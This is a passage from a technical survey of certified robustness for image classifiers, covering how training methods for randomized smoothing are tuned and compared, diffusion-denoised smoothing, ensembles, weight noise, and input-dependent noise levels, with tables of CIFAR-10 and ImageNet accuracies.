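Sun and colleagues also tested the recipe's three components in every combination. Without the misleading noise, the classifier has 68.5% clean accuracy and 32.4% certified accuracy at r = 1.0. Without the extra sampling of easy images, it has 63.4% and 37.0%. Together with the complete recipe, these form a frontier with a hypervolume of

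18.5 × 12.4 + 13.4 × 4.6 + 9.3 × 1.9 ≈ 309.

The recipe now has a much larger area than CAT-RS's 227.6, but the comparison still includes only one CAT-RS classifier. Varying the weight λ in CAT-RS might raise its area just as much.

SmoothAdv is the clearest case of unequal tuning effort among smoothing methods. Jeong and Shin took its best configurations from a search by Salman and colleagues that, by their account, covered hundreds of models. At σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv has an ACR of 0.682 with default settings and 0.785 with searched ones. Consistency regularisation with λ = 20 falls between them at 0.742. At r = 2.0, the searched SmoothAdv classifier dominates consistency regularisation, with 45.6% clean and 17.7% certified accuracy against 43.8% and 16.3%. The default SmoothAdv classifier doesn't dominate it, because its clean accuracy is higher, at 50.2%, but its certified accuracy is lower,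 at 13.2%.

A large search benefits partly from luck. If 100 settings were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best score would be about 0.5 points above the average. That is enough to decide a close comparison, but not to explain differences of several points. Retraining with the best setting and new seeds removes this advantage.

Baselines need the same care. The two papers give these results for Gaussian training on CIFAR-10:

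| σ | Clean, Jeong and Shin | Clean, Sun and colleagues | Certified at 0.5, Jeong and Shin | Certified at 0.5, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 81.3% | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 42.8% | 45.7% |
| 1.0 | 47.2% | 51.5% | 34.0% | 36.5% |

Sun and colleagues average the training loss over four noisy copies of each image, as the best robust methods do. This is probably the main reason their baseline is stronger, though other differences in training may contribute.

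At σ = 0.25, the two papers have almost identical consistency classifiers, with about 76% clean accuracy and 58% certified accuracy at r = 0.5, but the apparent trade-off differs because their baselines do. The method gains 15.4 points of certified accuracy and loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy relative to the weaker baseline, but gains 7.5 and loses 5.5 relative to the stronger one.

Sun and colleagues' paper also uses the weaker baseline in its test of the three components at σ = 0.5. The Gaussian classifier there has 65.7% clean accuracy and 22.0% certified accuracy at r = 1.0, compared with 68.7% and 23.7% in the main table. The version without misleading noise improves on both of the weaker classifier's accuracies. It doesn't dominate the stronger classifier, because it loses 0.2 points of clean accuracy, but that is still an excellent trade for a gain of 8.7 points in certified accuracy.

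### A search with the same budget for every method

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tested how much unequal tuning had distorted results in a related field, certified training with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP certifies an ordinary network without noise or voting. It starts from the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every possible output. The image is certified if the correct class has the highest score for every output within the final ranges. The attacker's limit applies to the change in each pixel value separately, rather than to the ℓ2 norm of the whole change.

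Training methods in this field also trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers had compared them at a single setting. Some authors tuned by hand, and others searched a grid for the highest certified accuracy alone. Kaulen and colleagues replaced this with a search for the whole frontier:

1. Define a range for every training setting that might matter, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the strength of the attack and the method's own trade-off weight.
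2. Train a network with one combination of settings, then measure its clean accuracy and a quick underestimate of its certified accuracy.
3. Fit a statistical model to each of the two accuracies. The models predict the results of untried combinations and how uncertain those predictions are.
4. Train the combination with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, ignoring results below preset minimums for either accuracy.
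5. Run 100 trials from each of three random seeds, 300 per benchmark, and merge the three frontiers.
6. Certify representative networks from the merged frontier with a slower and more exact procedure, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The table compares some of the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with those from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that had already tuned the methods systematically. IBP and CROWN-IBP are the older methods, and SABR and MTL-IBP are recent ones that combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

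| Method | Limit 2/255, CTBench | Limit 2/255, search | Limit 8/255, CTBench | Limit 8/255, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5, 56.0 | 69.2, 56.0 | 48.5, 35.3 | 51.0, 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6, 57.1 | 76.3, 60.9 | 48.3, 32.6 | 52.5, 34.4 |
| SABR | 77.9, 63.6 | 80.2, 64.4 | 52.7, 35.3 | 56.1, 34.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8, 64.4 | 79.9, 64.5 | 54.3, 35.4 | 54.2, 35.3 |

The search removed much of the older methods' apparent disadvantage. At the smaller limit, CROWN-IBP had trailed MTL-IBP by 11.2 points in clean accuracy and 7.3 points in certified accuracy. After the search, it trailed by about 3.5 points in each. At the larger limit, IBP and MTL-IBP have nearly the same certified accuracy, and the gap in clean accuracy fell from 5.8 points to 3.2. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to gradually shifting from the ordinary loss to the certified loss during training,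 a step that later users of the older methods had dropped.

Some advances remained after better tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the joint frontier. SABR leads at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, so their frontiers cross. On CIFAR-10, the same two methods form the joint frontier at the smaller limit, while all four are on it at the larger one.

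Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is customary in the field, then measured the effect of doing so. They repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. The frontier tuned on test images dominated the one tuned on validation images for every method at the smaller limit, and almost always at the larger one. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated accuracy on new images. Some of the gap may instead arise because holding out images can leave fewer to train on.

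Luck also affected individual points. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the frontier networks with three seeds, some networks dominated others. The team therefore treats a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed between seeds.

In one check, they kept the published MTL-IBP settings and varied only the trade-off weight, over 20 values from 10⁻⁶ to 1. The full 300-trial search was competitive with this sweep at both limits and partly better at the smaller one. So a sweep of one weight can come close to the full search if the other settings are already good. Finding those settings also takes tuning, and a new method should not get more tuning than the baseline.

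This study's design also works for smoothed classifiers, because it needs only two accuracies and a list of training settings. Its rankings and the size of its corrections do not carry over, because smoothing uses different training losses and a different norm, and σ adds a setting that limits the certified radius. Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other kinds of perturbation. Still, systematic tuning changed an established baseline's clean accuracy by nine points, so a gap of one or two points between smoothing methods is weak evidence that one method's frontier is higher.

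None of the smoothing papers compared here contains an equal-budget search of this kind. Salman and colleagues searched widely for one method, Jeong and Shin swept one weight, and Sun and colleagues compared methods mostly at their published settings. Training time is one obstacle. At the speed Jeong and Shin measured, 300 SmoothAdv runs would take 6,930 hours on one of their graphics cards, while a 20-point sweep would take 462 hours.

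### A protocol for comparing two methods

1. Before training, write down the radius r, the minimum acceptable clean and certified accuracies, the noise levels and the certification settings.
2. Give each method the same number of training runs or the same computing time, and state which. Include Gaussian training, with as many noisy copies per image as the robust methods use.
3. Hold out part of the training set and choose all settings on it. A small certification budget is enough to discard poor settings if its ceiling is above r.
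4. Retrain the chosen settings on the full training set with at least three seeds, then certify those classifiers on the test set at the standard budget.
5. Test for dominance between the seed averages. Treat gaps no larger than the variation between seeds as ties.
6. If neither method dominates, give the difference in certified accuracy at the minimum clean accuracy from step 1, then the ranges of clean accuracy in which each method leads.
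7. Add hypervolume only if readers need a single ranking. Use the minimums from step 1 as the reference point, and say whether the order changes when each of them moves by five points.

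## Raising the frontier with a better base classifier

Raising λ moves a classifier along the frontier. A new classifier raises the frontier itself if its certified accuracy at r is higher than that of every earlier classifier with at least the same clean accuracy. It can do this just by filling a gap between two trained classifiers, so dominating a classifier that was on the frontier is stronger evidence of a better base classifier. The comparison should also keep σ fixed, because changing σ also trades clean accuracy against certified robustness.

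### Changing the training examples

The easy-image recipe of Sun and colleagues keeps the network and the noise level of Gaussian training. After a warm-up period, it changes the training examples in three ways:

1. It drops the hard images but keeps the number of training steps the same, so the remaining images come up more often.
2. It samples easy images more often. Every ten epochs, the base classifier labels 16 noisy copies of each image, which gives a lower bound on the correct label's probability at α = 0.1. The sampling weight is Φ⁻¹(bound)/Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 1 if that is larger. An image with all 16 copies correct gets a weight of 1.64, one with 15 correct gets 1.13, and all others get 1.
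3. It replaces random noise with misleading noise. If the base classifier labels a noisy copy correctly, the method takes a gradient step that makes an error more likely and rescales the noise to its original length. It repeats this until the label is wrong or the steps run out.

The third change relies on the fact that two Gaussian noise vectors of the same length have the same probability density. The search can therefore go anywhere on a sphere, whereas CAT-RS stays near the original draw. However, the training noise is no longer Gaussian, because the search favours directions in which the classifier fails.

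Sun and colleagues tested every combination of the three changes. These are their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, with both of the paper's Gaussian baselines.

| Changes to Gaussian training | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, baseline in the ablation | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| None, baseline in the main table | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Drop hard images | 68.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% |
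| Sample easy images more | 68.1% | 50.3% | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Misleading noise | 63.4% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 22.1% |
| Drop and sample | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |
| Drop and misleading noise | 63.4% | 50.1% | 37.0% | 24.4% |
| Sample and misleading noise | 56.1% | 47.3% | 38.6% | 29.1% |
| All three | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Dropping hard images gives higher clean and certified accuracy than the ablation's own baseline. Compared with the stronger baseline, it lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raises certified accuracy at r = 0.5 by 3.8 points.

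The classifier that combines dropping and sampling does better still. At r = 0.5, it dominates all the robust methods that Sun and colleagues tabulate at this noise level, including CAT-RS, which has 62.3% clean accuracy and 50.5% certified accuracy. It loses this advantage at larger radii. At r = 1.0, SmoothAdv has 33.7% certified accuracy, 1.3 points higher than this classifier, though its clean accuracy is 3.2 points lower.

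Misleading noise has an effect more like increasing λ. Adding it to the other two changes lowers clean accuracy by 9.2 points and raises certified accuracy at r = 1.5 by 12.3 points.

At σ = 0.25, the comparison is simpler because the ablation and the main table use the same baseline. Sampling easy images more often leaves clean accuracy at 81.3% and raises certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.3%. Certified accuracy also rises at the other two listed radii, 0.25 and 0.75. The new classifier therefore dominates the Gaussian-trained one at the same noise level, with the same network and data. Gaussian training probably includes too much training on images that the classifier will get wrong anyway, so some of it can shift to other images without lowering clean accuracy.

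Sun and colleagues report ImageNet results only for the complete recipe. With a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, it has 55.5% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy at r = 1.0, compared with 57.2% and 37.2% for Gaussian training. Consistency regularisation has the highest certified accuracy among the robust methods at this radius, 44.0%. None of these methods reaches the clean accuracy of Gaussian training. Changing the base classifier itself produced much larger gains.

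### Denoising each copy before classifying it

An ordinary image classifier performs badly on noisy images, which is why smoothing normally needs a specially trained network. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by placing a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier:

f(x + ε) = classifier(denoiser(x + ε)).

The certificate stays valid because the denoiser is part of f. However, the first denoisers were too weak to match Gaussian training. In the ImageNet figures that Carlini and colleagues collected, the original denoising method has 33% certified accuracy at r = 0.5, compared with 49% for Gaussian training.

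Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to undo a process that gradually turns an image into pure noise. At timestep t of that process, the noisy image is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I),

and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two kinds of noisy image have to be matched:

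1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Multiply the result by √α_t, which reduces the noise variance to α_tσ². This equals the diffusion model's variance, 1 − α_t, when σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. Choose the timestep at which this holds.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Give the estimate to the classifier and count its label as one vote.

For example, σ = 0.5 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1.0 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1. The matching condition then gives α_t = 0.5. The cosine schedule, a common choice for α_t, reaches this value about halfway through the diffusion process.

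A single denoising step works better here than the many steps a diffusion model takes to generate a new image. Each further step of the standard process adds fresh noise, which removes information about the original image, and the model fills in details that were never there. One step gives a blurry image that is usually still recognisable as the right object. It also needs only one pass through the diffusion model for each noisy copy, instead of hundreds.

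Carlini and colleagues found that a sampler that adds no fresh noise can give higher accuracy than single-step denoising. With 35 passes per image, it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised copies from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5, and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. For a more accurate classifier, the gain at σ = 0.5 was only 1.5 points. Using 35 passes for each of 100,000 noisy copies would make certification take far more computation.

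Carlini and colleagues also asked why diffusion models beat the earlier denoisers even when both run only once. They trained CIFAR-10 diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured how well the same classifier labelled the denoised images at σ = 0.5.

| Noise in the denoiser's training | Accuracy on denoised images |
|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 only | 60.1% |
| σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 68.1% |
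| every σ from 0 to 1.0 | 71.6% |
| the full range used for diffusion models | 72.3% |

Surprisingly, a denoiser trained only at the test noise level does worst. Adding two other noise levels to its training gives most of the 12-point gain. One diffusion model also works for every σ, so an experimenter can trace the effect of σ by repeating only the certification runs, without retraining.

### The gain on ImageNet

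The table compares this method with Gaussian training on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, whose own method varies σ, repeats the experiment by Carlini and colleagues with the same models.

| Radius | ResNet-50, Gaussian training | Diffusion denoising, repeat | Gain of the repeat in points | Diffusion denoising, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2% | 74.4% | 17.2 | 77.1% |
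| 0.5 | 45.8% | 64.4% | 18.6 | 67.8% |
| 1.0 | 37.2% | 52.4% | 15.2 | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 28.6% | 34.8% | 6.2 | 38.1% |

Diffusion denoising beats Gaussian training at every listed radius, so it clearly raises the frontier at this noise level. The original and repeat results differ by two to three points, about as much as different test images could cause.

The gain at r = 1.5 is smaller partly because both denoising results use 10,000 noisy copies for certification, while Sun and colleagues used 100,000. Certifying r = 1.5 at σ = 0.5 allows at most 3 of 10,000 copies (0.03%) to receive a different label, compared with about 100 of 100,000 (0.10%).

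At the larger noise level of σ = 1.0, the original experiment has 60.0% clean accuracy and 29.5% certified accuracy at r = 2.0, which beats CAT-RS on a ResNet-50 on both measures (43.6% and 26.8%). At r = 3.0, however, its certified accuracy is only 13.1%, against 20.2% for CAT-RS. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds features of other classes when the noise is very strong. *DiffSmooth* (2023) instead attributes the weakness to the ordinary classifier and adds a further round of smoothing around each denoised copy. The small sampling budget must also contribute, since certifying r = 3.0 at σ = 1.0 again allows only 3 failures in 10,000 samples.

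Denoising also adds computation to each vote. Even on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' system handles 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics card. At 100,000 copies per image, one image takes two minutes and the full test set takes 14 days.

### Model size and extra data

The ImageNet comparison changes model size and training data as well as the method. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, whereas a ResNet-50 has about 26 million. The classifier was also trained on more images than the ImageNet training set contains. Training a network of that size directly on noisy images would have separated the effect of denoising from that of scale, but Carlini and colleagues did not do this.

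The CIFAR-10 results allow a partial separation. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) put the same 50-million-parameter denoiser in front of a ResNet-110, the small network that most smoothing papers use on CIFAR-10. The next table combines their results at σ = 0.25 with those of Carlini and colleagues and, in the first row, Sun and colleagues. Fine-tuning means training the classifier further on denoised images. WRN is a Wide-ResNet with 36 million parameters, and ViT is a vision transformer with 87 million.

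| Base classifier | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, Gaussian training | no | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| Denoiser + ResNet-110 | no | 78.4% | 45.2% |
| Denoiser + ResNet-110, fine-tuned | no | 79.0% | 57.0% |
| Denoiser + WRN | no | 83.8% | 55.7% |
| Denoiser + WRN, fine-tuned | no | 85.9% | 63.8% |
| Denoiser + ViT | yes | 88.1% | 63.0% |
| Denoiser + ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 91.2% | 65.5% |

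Adding a denoiser to the small classifier gives lower clean and certified accuracy than Gaussian training, though Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. Fine-tuning raises certified accuracy by about 12 points, but clean accuracy remains below that of Gaussian training.

Replacing the fine-tuned ResNet-110 with the fine-tuned WRN raises both accuracies by about seven points without extra data. The most likely reason is the classifier's capacity, although the two papers also differ in their fine-tuning and test images. The fine-tuned WRN dominates all 21 of the classifiers that Sun and colleagues tabulate at this radius. A higher frontier therefore doesn't require extra data, but no row lets us separate the benefit of the denoiser from that of its 50 million parameters.

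The last step, to the fine-tuned ViT, adds 5.3 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 points of certified accuracy. Both the extra data and the larger classifier may contribute. A SmoothAdv result better isolates the effect of data. In the figures that Carlini and colleagues list, its best classifier at r = 0.5 has 75.6% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy without extra data, and 80.1% clean and 63.4% certified accuracy with it. More data can raise the frontier by around five points on each axis even without a denoiser.

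These comparisons suggest that much of the 15-point gain at r = 1.0 on ImageNet comes from the stronger classifier and its training data, but the exact share is unknown. A comparison of training losses should therefore hold the denoiser fixed too.

### Correcting for imperfect denoising

Fine-tuning helps because denoised images differ from natural ones. The output of a single denoising step can be written as

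denoised image = x + σ(ε − ε̂),

where ε is the noise actually added, divided by σ, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. If the estimate were perfect, the classifier would receive the original image. Any error in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the gap on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew with σ, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of visual similarity.

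Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on images that had been corrupted with random noise and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues choose noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify. They draw random noise, run the denoiser and the classifier, and take one gradient step on the noise to increase the classifier's loss. They then add the altered noise to the original image, denoise it, and train the classifier on the result. The diffusion model does not change, so the method takes much less compute than training a better denoiser.

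On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, random-noise fine-tuning gave their ResNet-110 72.8% clean accuracy and 42.8% certified accuracy at r = 1.0. Adversarial fine-tuning gave 75.2% and 46.6%. Both methods have higher clean and certified accuracy than CAT-RS (62.3% and 38.5%). However, the 42.8% baseline is 6.4 points above what Carlini and colleagues reported for the larger WRN after the same kind of fine-tuning. This unexplained gap is larger than the 3.8-point gain from adversarial fine-tuning.

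The ImageNet results at σ = 0.5 use a BEiT-v2 classifier with 87 million parameters.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 54% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 76% | 68% | 59% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial noise | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% |

Each row dominates the one above it. These would be the best ImageNet figures in this section at σ = 0.5, but they come from only 100 test images, so one percentage point is one image. At r = 1.0, adversarial noise gives five more certified images than random noise. Even if the two classifiers disagreed only on those five images, McNemar's test would give a 6% probability of a split this uneven by chance. The 16-image improvement over the classifier without fine-tuning at r = 1.5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

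On MNIST, the denoised classifiers of Hedayatnia and colleagues lead only at the largest listed radius, 1.25, where the best has 92.0% certified accuracy against 88.3% for SmoothMix. SmoothMix is listed with 98.2% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 and 99.4% clean accuracy, while none of the denoised classifiers exceeds 96.0% clean accuracy. An ordinary network trained on noisy digits is already so accurate that the denoiser's errors outweigh its benefit at small radii.

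Diffusion denoising remains the main way to raise certified accuracy on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing type of certified network that needs no sampling, names it as the advance that improved smoothing on that dataset.

### Ensembles

In 2022, Horváth and colleagues used an ensemble as the base classifier, averaging the outputs of separately trained networks. Averaging makes the output vary less from one noisy copy of the input to the next.

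To see why this enlarges the radius, let the margin be the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose that over the noisy copies of an image the margin is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The correct label then has probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, and the certified radius is σ. Now average k networks with the same mean margin, whose margins have a correlation of ρ. The variance becomes

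(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between networks, averaging three of them reduces the variance to 0.67 of a single network's and raises the certified radius to 1.22σ. Ten networks give 1.35σ. The radius can't exceed 1.41σ however many networks are used, because averaging doesn't remove the variation they share.

Ensembling does not change the mean margin in this model, so no image changes from right to wrong. Ensembles should therefore raise certified accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. An image with a negative mean margin stays misclassified, and its correct label becomes less likely.

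The published figures support this, although the gains are modest. Carlini and colleagues list an ImageNet ensemble with 57.0% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 44.6% at r = 1.0 and 38.4% at r = 1.5. A single network trained with consistency regularisation has 55.0%, 44.0% and 34.0% on the same three measures. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5, the ensemble has 76.8% clean and 60.4% certified accuracy, compared with 75.8% and 58.1% for consistency regularisation.

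At r = 1.5 on ImageNet, the ensemble matches the 38.1% certified accuracy of diffusion denoising, but its clean accuracy is 20 points lower. Training and certifying the ensemble also takes more compute as the number of networks grows, so a fair baseline would be one larger network with the same total compute.

### Adding noise to the weights

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) adds random noise to the network's weights as well as to the input, so each vote uses a new noisy image and a new noisy copy of the network.

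Jin and colleagues prove a bound on this classifier's error on new data that also holds under small perturbations. Both the bound and the radius improve as the spectral norms of the weight matrices fall. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Computing these norms for a large network is slow, so they penalise a quantity that is faster to compute. They remove the nonlinear parts of the network, pass Gaussian noise through what is left and penalise correlations between the outputs. Applying the penalty once per epoch lengthens training by 3.3% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

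Jin and colleagues plot a modest gain in certified accuracy on four datasets, with little change in clean accuracy. This is weak evidence for a higher frontier at a fixed σ, because σ varies between networks. For each network, they use the largest σ at which noise in the weights lowers training accuracy by no more than a set tolerance, 2% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. A network with smaller spectral norms tolerates more noise and so gets a larger σ, which alone can enlarge its certified radii.

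Their radii also come from a different formula,

R = σ√(−2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)),

and they caution that their results are not comparable with those for standard smoothing. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this formula gives 1.80σ, while the usual one gives 2.33σ. The usual formula should be valid here too. One can treat the average over weight noise as a base classifier that returns probabilities, and the proof by Salman and colleagues covers that case. Certifying both networks with the usual formula at the same σ would show whether the penalty itself raises the frontier.

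### Tighter certificates

Ettedgui and colleagues propose a certificate that also tests the base classifier under other noise distributions, which can raise certified accuracy without retraining. Each extra measurement rules out some of the base classifiers consistent with the observed p_A, so the worst case among those that remain can only become milder.

In the earlier example, where the interval was widened to run from −1.25 to 1.25 and σ = 1.5, the certified radius at the centre is 0.36. That radius is calculated for the worst case, a half-space whose boundary lies 0.36 from the centre. If we also sample with σ = 0.75, this half-space would give the label 69% of the samples, but the interval gives it 90%. This rules out the half-space, so the guaranteed radius can be larger than 0.36.

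Ettedgui and colleagues study how much robustness certificates could improve for cone-shaped decision regions under noise drawn uniformly from a ball. The usual certificate underestimates robustness more as the cone narrows and as the number of dimensions grows. For the narrowest cones in high dimensions, the guaranteed probability of the label after an attack approaches 0, while the true probability approaches 1. Closing such gaps generally requires an impractical number of noise distributions, but prior knowledge of the boundary's shape can sharply reduce that number.

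On a plot of certified accuracy against clean accuracy, a tighter certificate moves each classifier straight up. Some classifiers move further than others, so the ranking may change. A comparison of training methods should therefore use the same certificate for every classifier, including the baselines.

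## Choosing the noise level separately for each input

A better base classifier raises the frontier at every noise level, but the developer still has to choose one σ for all images, and the best σ differs from image to image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev used an ordinary classifier behind a diffusion denoiser and found that the σ with the largest certified radius varied substantially across CIFAR-10 test images.

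Their results for fixed noise levels show the drawback of using one σ for every image. The classifier labels at least 38.6% of the images correctly at σ = 0.25 but not at σ = 1.0. But at σ = 1.0, 4.9% of the images have a certified radius of at least 2.0, far above the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25.

Noise tolerance also differs between classes. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, raised σ for each CIFAR-10 training image until the correct label lost its majority. For ship images, the correct label kept its majority at much higher noise than for other classes, possibly because of the sea in the background.

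### Why a free choice of σ breaks the certificate

The obvious method is to search for the σ that gives each input the largest certified radius. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient ascent on σ. The usual certificate assumes that σ is the same at every input, but the system would search again at a perturbed input and could choose a different σ.

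Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, give a counterexample in the plane. The base classifier returns label 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and label 0 elsewhere. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing with σ. With σ = 20, label 0 has a probability of 0.99995 and the formula gives a radius of about 77. The origin is 50 away, so according to the certificate it should also get label 0. But a search that starts from σ = 0.25 at the origin settles on an even smaller σ, and the smoothed classifier returns label 1 there.

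In high dimensions, a small change in σ can do the same damage. Noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie at a nearly constant distance from it, 27.7 ± 0.4 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 ± 0.3 at σ = 0.45. The two sets hardly overlap, so a base classifier could label them differently even though they come from the same image.

Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much σ may vary. If p_A = 0.999 at a CIFAR-10 image, the certificate cannot cover any point where σ is less than 0.953 times its value at the image. The limit is 0.908 for MNIST and 0.994 for ImageNet. These limits apply even at distance zero, and at larger distances the two values of σ must be closer still. An appendix to *SmoothMix* (2021) proves separately that the guarantee shrinks rapidly with dimension when σ varies. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns of the problem in methods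 whose noise depends on the input.

The limits assume that we know only p_A at one noise level. A valid method must therefore restrict how σ changes near the input or also measure the votes at other noise levels.

### Stored regions

Alfarra and colleagues recognised the problem and added a memory that stores every classified input with its label and certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region, the system gives it the stored label and shrinks its region to fit inside the stored one. If the new input lies outside but its region overlaps a stored region with a different label, the system shrinks the new region until the two no longer overlap. A 2021 method by Lei Wang, Runtian Zhai and colleagues also stores regions and keeps σ constant within each.

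Alfarra and colleagues report raising the best certified accuracy of Gaussian-trained networks on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% without retraining. Part of this gain may come from extra tuning, since they also chose the number of search steps that gave the best result at each radius.

Súkeník and colleagues object that an input's label now depends on which inputs came before it, so an attacker could manipulate the order. Two phones running the same classifier would also have to share their memories. Otherwise, one could certify a region where the other returns a different label.

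Their most serious objection is that the memory can make large radii valid however fragile the network is. Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping regions with different labels, so the memory never had to correct anything. But test images are so far apart that one could assign every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5 without creating an overlap, and the memory would make those radii valid too. Certified accuracies from stored regions are therefore not comparable with ordinary ones.

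### Slowly varying noise

Súkeník and colleagues instead let σ vary so slowly that a certificate can allow for the change. Their noise level is

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(s(D(x) − m)),

where D(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level, and m is a constant. With the rate s = 0.01, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes σ by at most about 1%. To certify a radius, they check the smallest and largest σ that could occur at each distance.

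This certificate is valid without a memory, but it lets σ vary only slightly between inputs. An image with an average neighbour distance of 10 gets a σ only 5% larger than one with a distance of 5. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy improved for σ_b = 0.12 and 0.25, mostly near the maximum radius, but was generally worse for 0.5. Clean accuracy over eight runs did not differ significantly from that of a fixed σ at any noise level.

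### The multi-scale cascade

Jeong and Shin try several fixed noise levels σ in order, from largest to smallest. The system returns the first label to win a majority, and abstains if no level produces one. It uses the same diffusion denoiser at every level.

Suppose the cascade stops at σ_k. A perturbation could change the answer in two ways. The returned label could lose its majority at σ_k, or a different label could gain a majority at a larger noise level that the cascade had passed over. The certified radius is the smaller of the distances needed for these two events:

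R = min[σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A), the smallest σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − q_j) over the levels passed over],

where q_j is the highest probability of any other label at σ_j. For example, suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.45 and "dog" 0.30 at σ = 1.0, so the cascade moves on. At σ = 0.5, "cat" has 0.90. It could lose that majority at a distance of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, but "dog" could gain one at σ = 1.0 at a distance of 1.0 × 0.52 = 0.52. The certified radius is 0.52. It does not matter if "cat" gains a majority at σ = 1.0, because the answer stays the same.

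In practice, sampling gives a lower bound on p_A and upper bounds on the q_j. The method divides α by the number of noise levels tried, so the total failure probability is at most α.

The table shows Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 results with 10,000 noisy copies. They fine-tuned one denoiser for this purpose and used it for every row.

| System | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
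|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 90.3% | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 75.1% | 53.3% | 32.5% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5 | 85.1% | 53.3% | 32.9% | 14.9% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 52.6% | 36.7% | 24.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| Cascade of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 79.6% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 16.2% | 8.8% |

This is strong evidence that choosing σ for each input can raise the frontier. At r = 1.0, the two-level cascade has 10 points more clean accuracy than the classifier with σ = 0.5 and about the same certified accuracy. At r = 2.0, the three-level cascade has 27 points more clean accuracy than the classifier with σ = 1.0 and no loss of certified accuracy. At r = 0.5, however, the classifier with σ = 0.25 dominates both cascades.

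A wrong majority at a large σ is final in the cascade, even if a smaller σ would give the right label. With the original denoiser, the classifier at σ = 1.0 had no clear majority on 43.8% of images and a wrong one on 7.6%. The three-level cascade reduced the share of images with no clear majority to 5.0%, but increased the share with a wrong majority to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the denoiser partly to make such errors less confident, so that the cascade would move on to a smaller σ.

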